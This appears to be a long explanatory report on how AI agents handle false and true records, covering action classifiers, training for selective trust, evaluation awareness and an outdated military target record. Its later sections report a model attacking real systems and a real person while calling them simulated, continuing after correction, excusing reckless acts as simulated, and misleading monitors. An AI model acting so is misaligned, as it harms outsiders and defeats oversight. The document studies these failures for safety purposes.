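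Developers therefore add checks outside the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives the current state of the files, which can expose an agent's false belief that there is nothing to lose.

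Anthropic compared this classifier with human reviewers by slipping one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users, but real users also approve nearly all approval requests. A deletion that looks routine because of a false record would be harder for either the testers or the classifier to catch than these clearly dangerous commands.

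Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the poor result for human reviewers if people review better when they are asked less often and shown more. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action.

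## Training models to doubt false data

Gates and classifiers can block a harmful action, but they don't change how the model responds to what it reads. Developers can also try to train the model in selective reliance, which means using outside information when it is sound and rejecting it when it is not.

Training on imperfect inputs predates AI agents. Researchers who train robots in simulators randomly vary textures, masses and friction so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range seen in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this idea to agents by adding noisy text, irrelevant tools, misleading tool descriptions and temporary errors to training runs. For retrieval, Ori Yoran and colleagues found in 2023 that about 1,000 training examples, some with useful passages and some with irrelevant ones, could teach a model to use the first kind and ignore the second.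 A false passage is harder to reject than an irrelevant one because it answers the question.

### Small gains from standard methods

Yang and colleagues tried several common training methods on three models that answer factual questions with web search. They trained a small add-on to each model instead of adjusting all its weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. One version used 194 runs in which the search results were true and the model answered correctly. Another added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.

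The researchers used 327 pairs of responses to false search results for preference training. The model learned to favour the response in each pair that resisted the false result over the one that repeated it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training favours the answers that score above average. The researchers used 452 questions, gave the model each one twice, once with true search results and once with corrupted ones, and rewarded only correct answers.

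Each table cell gives two changes in percentage points. The first is in accuracy with true results, and the second is in the adoption rate with false results. A good method would keep the first near zero or above and make the second strongly negative.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true results | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
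| Fine-tuning with added examples of resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.7 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models. The largest drop was in Qwen3-30B, from 83.1% to 78.4%, while that model's accuracy with true results fell by 1.7 points. The loss of accuracy could be due to chance, as could the smaller drops in adoption for the other two models. Fine-tuning on true results lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate by 6.1 points, more than preference training did, but also lowered its accuracy by 7.2 points.

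These were small training runs, so they don't show that the methods can't work. Qwen3-30B also wrote the fine-tuning examples for all three models, which may be why fine-tuning did the most damage to the other two. In reinforcement learning, each model learned from its own answers, and accuracy barely changed. But the reward gave models little reason to reject false results. In three of the four kinds of corrupted example, the true answer was missing from the search results, so a model probably had to remember it to get any reward. If it couldn't, all its attempts failed equally and it learned nothing from the question.

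Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, on Gemma-4-12B. They trained three versions, with false search results in between 10% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy with true search results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and the adoption rate rose slightly. The trained models received the planted answer on at most 180 of the 418 test questions, compared with 359 before training, probably because they searched less. They therefore repeated fewer planted answers in total, but this doesn't show that they learned to judge search results.

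### A signal that models do not use

A model can repeat a false value even when its internal state reflects that something is wrong. Yang and colleagues recorded the internal states of the same three models just after they read the output of a code tool. For each model, they trained a probe on these states to distinguish correct outputs from false ones, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the output. The probes separated the two almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.993 and 1.000.

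This fits the earlier finding that Qwen models often worked out the right number and then reported the tool's number anyway. It suggests that the models have the signal but don't act on it. But the probes may have detected something simpler than a conflict with the right answer, since some of the false outputs, such as those with a reversed sign, may have looked unusual.

The researchers tested whether they could use the signal to change the models' behaviour by steering, which means altering a model's internal state while it works. They measured the average difference between a model's state after false outputs and its state after correct ones on 200 problems, then added a multiple of that difference while the model solved 100 new problems. If the difference represented doubt, adding it should make models reject false outputs and still accept correct ones.

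| Model | Steering strength | Accuracy with correct outputs | Adoption rate with false outputs | Accuracy with false outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
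| | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

With gentle steering, Qwen3-30B repeated fewer false outputs and gave more right answers. At full strength, it repeated almost none but got nearly everything wrong. GPT-OSS-20B adopted false outputs 15 points less often at full strength, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose by 18 points. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy with false outputs rose to 36% when the researchers steered it in the opposite direction. Steering along the measured difference therefore does not simply raise or lower a model's doubt, although steering other parts of the network might work better.

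A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and have a separate program read the probe and hold a payment when the probe indicates a false value. This would require access to the model's internal state, which a shop using a commercial model usually doesn't have. It also wouldn't help with a false parcel record that reads exactly like a true one, because both would produce the same internal state. A false arithmetic result is different because the model can work out the right answer from the question.

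### Training on misleading guidance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested selective reliance more directly. They gave models workflows, which are lists of steps for completing a task, and varied only the quality of the steps. Their benchmark, Box²-Bench, has five conditions:

- No workflow.
- A good workflow, with useful steps throughout.
- A partial workflow, which starts with useful steps and then stops.
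- A mixed workflow, which starts with the same useful steps but continues with misleading ones.
- A bad workflow, which is misleading from the start.

One model wrote the workflows and another checked that the bad ones were plausible and that none revealed the answer. One example problem was to count the rearrangements of six items that return every item to its place after six repetitions. A mixed workflow stated this correctly in its early steps, but its later steps counted only rearrangements that need exactly six repetitions, leaving out those that need one, two or three.

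Rejecting a bad workflow is easier than rejecting a false parcel status, because a workflow is advice rather than a record and a model can compare it with the task. Both require the model to judge text that is usually helpful.

Wang and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 on maths, programming, web search and office tools. Bad workflows lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Good workflows raised it in eight. Mixed workflows did worse than partial ones in ten combinations, so models often kept following a workflow after it had become misleading. Each task type had only 30 tasks, so the individual differences are rough, but the pattern is consistent.

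They then trained two smaller models using only bad workflows. Each fine-tuning example contained a problem, a misleading workflow written by another model, and a correct solution. There were 2,555 examples for maths and 8,203 for single steps in a simulated online shop called WebShop. They continued training the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, again using bad workflows, and rewarded success however the model achieved it.

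The maths test was AIME 2026, a US competition with 30 problems, and the shopping test had 500 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Test | Model | None | Good | Partial | Mixed | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Original Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| AIME | After fine-tuning | 73.3 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| AIME | After reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
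| WebShop | Original Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 15.4 |
| WebShop | After fine-tuning | 30.8 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| WebShop | After reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 30.8 |

On AIME, bad workflows lowered the model's score by 20.0 points before fine-tuning and by 6.7 points after it, compared with the same model with no workflow. But good workflows, which had raised the score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3. After reinforcement learning, good workflows raised the score by 6.7 points, but bad ones lowered it by 16.7. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so by this measure the final model lost only one fewer problem to bad workflows than the original did.

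The WebShop results are more reliable because they cover more tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the harm from 9.8 points to 0.6 and the gain from 10.4 to 2.8. The smaller gain overstates the loss because the model had also become better at shopping without help. Its score with good workflows fell by only 2.0 points.

Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often workflows are bad. The fine-tuned AIME model scored 10 points lower than the original with good workflows and 20 points higher with bad ones, so it does better on average only if more than a third of workflows are bad. For WebShop, the threshold is about 12% after fine-tuning and about 5% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the AIME model matches the original with good workflows and outscores it with bad ones.

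Wang and colleagues also tried a reward based on how much better the model did with a bad workflow than it typically did with none. On AIME, the model trained this way scored 80.0% with good workflows and 60.0% with bad ones, one problem better than the version in the table, but neither reward was consistently better.

### False memories and other agents' answers

If the models had learned something general about outside information, training on workflows should also help them handle false records. Wang and colleagues tested this on stored memory, using the WebShop models without further training. Each model answered 30 questions three times, with access to an archive of past records. It received a true summary of the relevant memory, a summary with one false detail, or no summary.

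| Model | Correct, no summary | Correct, true summary | Correct, false summary | Searched archive, true summary | Searched archive, false summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 28.9% | 92.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 74.4% |

The final model searched the archive more often when the summary was false than when it was true, while the original did the opposite. The final model also kept nearly all the benefit of true summaries, so it had not simply learned to reject every summary. But the number of right answers with false summaries rose only from 9 to 12 out of 90, which could easily be chance.

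Training a model to search the archive more often achieves little if its searches rarely find the right answer. When the summary was false, the models were right only in runs where they searched, but the final model searched in 67 of these runs and was right in only 12. Even with no summary, the models found the right answer in the archive less than 30% of the time.

In another test, four copies of a model worked on the AIME problems and could read each other's answers. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 18.0% to 22.7%. In 150 attempts, the fine-tuned agents changed a wrong answer to a right one 11 times after reading another agent's work, and a right answer to a wrong one once. The original agents made each kind of change twice. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the improvement, bringing the success rate down to 18.7%.

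### Why bad examples alone can teach blanket rejection

Fine-tuning on bad workflows minimises a quantity called the loss, which for each example is

loss = −log π(correct solution | problem, bad workflow; θ)

Here π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the correct solution. Good workflows do not appear in this formula. As Wang and colleagues point out, two models that behave identically with bad workflows have the same loss, even if one uses good workflows and the other ignores them.

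A simple calculation shows when training rewards selective reliance. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose also that accepting a true record always leads to a right answer, and accepting a false one never does. Let p be the share of training records that are false, and N the chance that the model answers correctly, from memory or another source, after rejecting a record.

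| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts every record | 1 − p |
| Rejects every record | N |
| Accepts true records and rejects false ones | (1 − p) + pN |

Selective reliance outperforms blanket rejection by (1 − p)(1 − N). If every training record is false, p is 1 and the advantage is zero, so any selectivity the model learns depends on how it happens to generalise. The same is true of reinforcement learning on bad workflows alone, which restored some use of good workflows on AIME. The reward did not require this, and another model might not do it.

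The advantage is also zero if N is 1, because a model that can always manage without records gains nothing from using them. Selective reliance beats blanket acceptance by pN, which is zero if N is 0, because rejecting a false record then earns no more than accepting it. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning probably had this problem on questions the model couldn't answer from memory. One remedy is to give partial credit for saying the answer is uncertain or for passing the case to a person.

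The training data therefore needs both true and false records, with evidence to tell them apart, on tasks where the model sometimes has another way to get the answer. For the refund agent, a developer could create pairs of cases in which both order records are marked "lost in transit" but only one courier page shows a signature. Some pairs should have a correct order record and a faulty courier page, or the agent may learn to always trust the courier's page. The true and false records should also match in length and style, so that the agent can't identify the false ones by how the developer wrote them.

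The share of false records in the training data matters too. Suppose a warning sign, such as a missing scan time, appears on 80% of false records and 10% of true ones. If half the training records are false, a record with this sign is false 89% of the time, and the agent will learn to reject it. If only 0.5% of the shop's real records are false, a record with the sign is false just 4% of the time, so most of the customers the agent turns away because of it will be honest. A developer can still include many false records and give each one less weight in training. False records appear a hundred times as often here as they would in a set with the real proportions, so each should count for a hundredth as much as it would in that set.

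### Training on a mixture

Experiments broadly support training on a mix of good and bad inputs. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) studied models that receive arguments for right and wrong answers. Training only to resist wrong answers left the models unable to accept right ones, and training only to accept right answers had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

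In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to agents in simulated customer service, food delivery and travel booking. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning and added noise to some of the runs. In some noisy runs, a simulated user was vague or inconsistent, and in others, tools failed or returned incomplete, misleading or unnecessary information. At most half the runs for each task were noisy, and the training program made the noise harder to handle only once the agent did nearly as well with it as without it.

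The table shows average success rates for Qwen3-8B on food delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean runs only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy runs, with noise increasing | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Mixed training did best on both tests, so robustness did not reduce ordinary performance. An agent trained with noise in every run did barely better than one with no training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. This differs from blanket rejection, because even a noisy run contained some accurate returns.

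These results don't show how much of the gain came from resisting false data, because the tests also included vague users and broken tools. The trained agent may not have checked data more often. On shop tasks with noise, a version of Qwen3-8B trained this way made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for one trained on clean runs.

At least one company, Meituan, has used this kind of training in a released model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 simulated environments covering over 20 fields. Meituan added several types of imperfection to the training and gradually made them more complex. It says this substantially improved the model's performance under imperfect conditions. Some Meituan researchers also worked on *Learning to Act under Noise*.

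### Doubtful language and actual checking

A developer who rewards a model for sounding unsure may get cautious language without any checking. *DoubtBench*, a paper by Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi for a February 2027 conference, tested six small models on 6,400 puzzles with exact answers, such as keeping track of changes to a list. To separate doubt from checking, it used prompts that expressed self-doubt, told the model to check its answer, did both, or did neither.

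When the prompt already told the model to check, adding self-doubt changed accuracy by between −1.43 and +2.59 points, depending on the model. Three models improved and three got worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, when the prompt didn't ask for visible reasoning, self-doubt alone raised accuracy by 12.1 points, which would look impressive without a comparison. But an instruction to check raised it by 15.0 points, and adding self-doubt to that instruction raised it by only another 0.6, which could be chance.

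The study tested only one wording of each instruction, and none of the puzzles contained false data. A model that doubts its own answer rather than its source might also rely more on a false record. A prompt can instead tell the model to doubt the source. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable recovered part of the accuracy that groups of models lost to false passages, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passages were true.

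Ahuja and colleagues also compared two versions of one model, Tulu 3, before and after preference training. The instruction to check barely changed the earlier version's accuracy but raised the later version's by 1.8 points. This suggests that training can change how much a model benefits from the instruction, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models, and both solved fewer than a fifth of the puzzles without the instruction.

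### Putting the stakes into the reward

The reinforcement learning experiments with false search results, bad workflows and noisy tools rewarded right answers or completed tasks, with no extra penalty for irreversible mistakes. This training gives an agent no particular incentive to take more care when deleting a backup than when answering a quiz question.

A better reward could be based on the earlier rule about when to check. It would add the gain from acting on a true record, subtract the loss from acting on a false one, and subtract a penalty for each check. Leaving things alone would add nothing. Checking would then earn more than acting immediately whenever the rule favours a check.

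The training tasks should vary widely in how much harm a mistake would cause, and the context must contain enough information for the agent to tell the difference. For example, it might show whether the storage provider can restore a deleted file. Without this variety and information, the agent can learn only one level of caution for every task.

A common way of scoring attempts could undo this. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both had a model attempt the same task several times, then scored each attempt as

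A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Dividing by s removes the size of the stakes.

Suppose a record says a backup is obsolete. Deleting an obsolete backup saves £2,000, deleting one that the company needs costs £200,000, and a £5 check always reveals which it is. In each group of attempts, the agent checks first half the time. If the record is true, deleting immediately earns £2,000 and checking first earns £1,995, which become scores of +1 and −1. If the record is false, deleting immediately loses £200,000 and checking first loses £5, which become −1 and +1. Saving £5 therefore counts as much as avoiding a £200,000 loss. If 0.5% of records are false, 199 out of 200 groups train the agent not to check, even though checking is worth an average of £995 per deletion.

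A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. But a rare loss of £200,000 among gains of £2,000 could make training erratic. Including more false records and giving each one less weight would also help with this. If half the training records were false and each false record had a hundredth of the usual weight, a £200,000 loss would count as £2,000, and the agent would see such losses often enough to learn from them.

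## When models doubt data that is true

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true record. This can happen even if the model was never trained to doubt records, because its knowledge goes out of date. Its training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, but people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. When a current record conflicts with what the model learned before the cutoff, the record may be correct.

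### Why a surprising truth looks like a falsehood

Suppose a large courier firm went bankrupt last week and lost its undelivered parcels, and an employee adds a note saying so to the shop's order system. The refund agent's model was trained a year ago on data that showed the firm thriving, so it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 1 in 1,000. Even if such a note is 50 times as likely when the firm is bankrupt as when it is not, by Bayes' rule the note raises that probability only to about 5%.

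A fraudster could write the same note about a healthy firm, so a model that can't look anything up has to give the note the same 5% whether it is true or false. An independent source, such as a court register, could raise or lower that figure.

A model should assume that the current date is later than anything in its training data, because developers can only release a model after that data ends. It should also allow for some surprising events, since unlikely things happen every year. A model that treats its training cutoff as the present will require too much evidence before accepting ordinary news.

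### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ran only through 2024, accused him of trickery. The model had no internet connection at first, but once it could get current information, it accepted the date and apologised. It wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

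Access to search did not always remove a model's doubts. In February 2026 the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described Gemini 3 Pro answering questions about current events with a working search tool. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but in its reasoning it had described the 2026 news reports as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but it first spent time and computation treating the present as hypothetical. These are one user's examples, so they don't show how common the problem was.

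### Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots about it a little before 9 am Eastern time that day. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said the user's "confusion" might come from sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture. According to Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

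Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could also search the web. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center report that it searched and answered correctly when they asked the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame the automatic system that controls when ChatGPT searches. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. More news coverage existed by 5 January, but two other chatbots had answered correctly using what was available on the first morning.

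A filter for suspicious questions contributed to Perplexity's denial of a real event. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent fewer resources on the answer.

Models sometimes doubted the news even after finding it. In a test that Republic World (2026) published on 5 January, ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but presented them as speculative. Some caution was reasonable, because many of the pictures were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced several to Google's image tools. A model that correctly identified such a picture as fake could then wrongly conclude that the event was fake too.

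### From an implausible record to a suspected test

A model that finds its inputs implausible may conclude that someone has staged them. A model's belief that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is often correct because developers test models in invented companies with invented records, but a model can also form this belief during real work.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of standard evaluation, but it also labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. At these rates, if 1 in 1,000 conversations were an evaluation, about 98% of those it labelled as evaluations would be real use. Many of its mistakes were understandable, since the users were informally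 testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Models mention suspecting a test or simulation much less often when nobody asks them about it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations. In an addendum to a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI reported that a later model suspected it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

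These rates are low, but models may be most suspicious in tasks where mistakes would do the most harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The first real task of that kind would look just as suspicious.

### Real systems treated as a simulation

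In 2026 a model mistook true data for false, acted on that mistake, and harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The prompt told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

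One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The prompt's claim about internet access was false data supplied at runtime, and the model kept believing it by treating true data as part of a simulation.

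Anthropic first said that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that they were in a simulation. In September, after further tests, it instead blamed "biased reasoning". Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

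Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with added evidence that the internet was real. At the point just before the model committed to its plan, this evidence raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. A line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

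The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar case in July. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project while describing that person as simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked the model whether this person was real. Its most common bad argument, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, a tool that many human programmers use. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026. In about 1%, it cited the agreement between independent sources. Agreement should count in favour of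 the data, and consulting more sources will not correct a model that treats it as a sign that the data is fake.

The researchers also ran simulated repeats in which they edited the model's notes to make clear that the person was real and outside the exercise. With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

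Disbelief therefore can't fully explain the attacks. If the model had attacked only because it thought the person was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model reached conclusions that let it finish its task, and they suspect training rewarded this habit, though they had little information about the training. Teaching a model what year it is would help with news questions but probably wouldn't have prevented these attacks.

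The model's claim that everything was simulated was also false data for the software meant to catch such behaviour, and could have misled it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### Whether suspicion makes models behave

Commenters under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* joked that a model that always suspects a test will always behave. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling simulated robots, found some evidence for this. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out a hazardous pour because "the eval probably wants the pour done".

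Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along in a simulation. They didn't test whether the suspicion caused the behaviour, but the correlation fits the Mythos 5 incidents, where the model thought it was in an exercise it was supposed to win.

Suspicion also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often, which may partly explain why they behaved better.

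### Reject, disbelieve or check

An agent that reads an implausible record can reject it, treat the whole situation as staged, or suspend judgement and check. The table shows each response to the note about the bankrupt courier.

| Response | If the note is true | If the note is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the note | Refuses refunds the shop owes | Avoids paying false claims |
| Treat the case as staged | May pay anyone, with real money | May pay anyone, with real money |
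| Hold the payment and check | Pays after a delay | Usually finds the error and refuses |

Treating the case as staged is the worst response, because the agent then has no reason to be careful. It is also bad reasoning. A refund helps someone or costs someone money only if the shop is real, so the agent should do whatever would be best in that case, even if it thinks a test is far more likely. In one replay, Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger's systems was already a good reason to stop, but when the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%.

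Rejecting the note is safer, but the agent will still be wrong whenever the world has changed. ChatGPT could have said that it had no information after September 2024, or searched, instead of telling users that the capture hadn't happened.

The evidence favours training models to suspend judgement and check. Gemini 3 and ChatGPT both corrected their errors once they had current information. But an agent also needs permission to stop if a check doesn't settle the question. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a task that had become impossible, the model stopped every time within four turns of losing its original target.

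Training can encourage models to accept that a task is impossible. Anthropic built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle that made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A partly trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these tasks lowered the average to about 2.8, while the released model scored about 4.1.

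Simulated training tasks can also teach models that bad behaviour is acceptable in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program was simulated. Developers can't do all their training on real systems, so they should penalise such acts even when the model correctly recognises a simulation.

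The main objection to constant checking is that it makes agents slow and unhelpful. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the impossible tasks. It trained another without them and penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

The objection is a good reason for an agent to investigate only surprising records that would change what it does, rather than every unfamiliar date. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the impossible tasks, and doubts that those tasks made the model lazy. A penalty for unnecessary questions can still make sense alongside them, because an agent can look up a courier's bankruptcy without asking the customer.

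## The Minab school strike: an outdated record in an AI-assisted targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A US target database still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. The entry had once been correct, but the building had been a school for about ten years.

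### The strike and its victims

The US has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it carried out the strike is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and the US is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

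Counts of the dead differ. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives figures from a UN fact-finding mission and from Minab's prosecutor. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, made its own assessment. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites what Iranian authorities told the New York Times. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the state media figures.

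| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | No figure |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | At least 157 | "The vast majority" |

The UN mission's count is probably the most reliable. Its investigators had months to work, Airwars reached the same total, and the prosecutor's count differs by only one. State media reported more children killed than any of these three sources reported for children and adults combined.

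The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Just Security, a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian object would be unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

### How the record reached the target list

Anyone can see the building's change of use in satellite images. What happened to the database entry is less certain, because those accounts come mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and other outlets. They fit together as follows:

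1. In images from 2013, the school building and the IRGC base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
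3. The building went through several reviews, but nobody updated the database.
4. Before the war, the software that officers use to develop targets displayed warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.
5. CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which manages the target database.
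6. The missiles hit the school during morning classes.

Specialist analysts designate targets years in advance. After that, an entry may go unexamined until commanders consider a strike, a former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The review just before a strike is therefore very important. US procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it here, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

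Old imagery can't fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, dating them to about 2019. The fence was up by 2016, so even those images should have shown a separate site. If the reported age is right, either nobody looked closely at the images or the old label was given more weight than what they showed.

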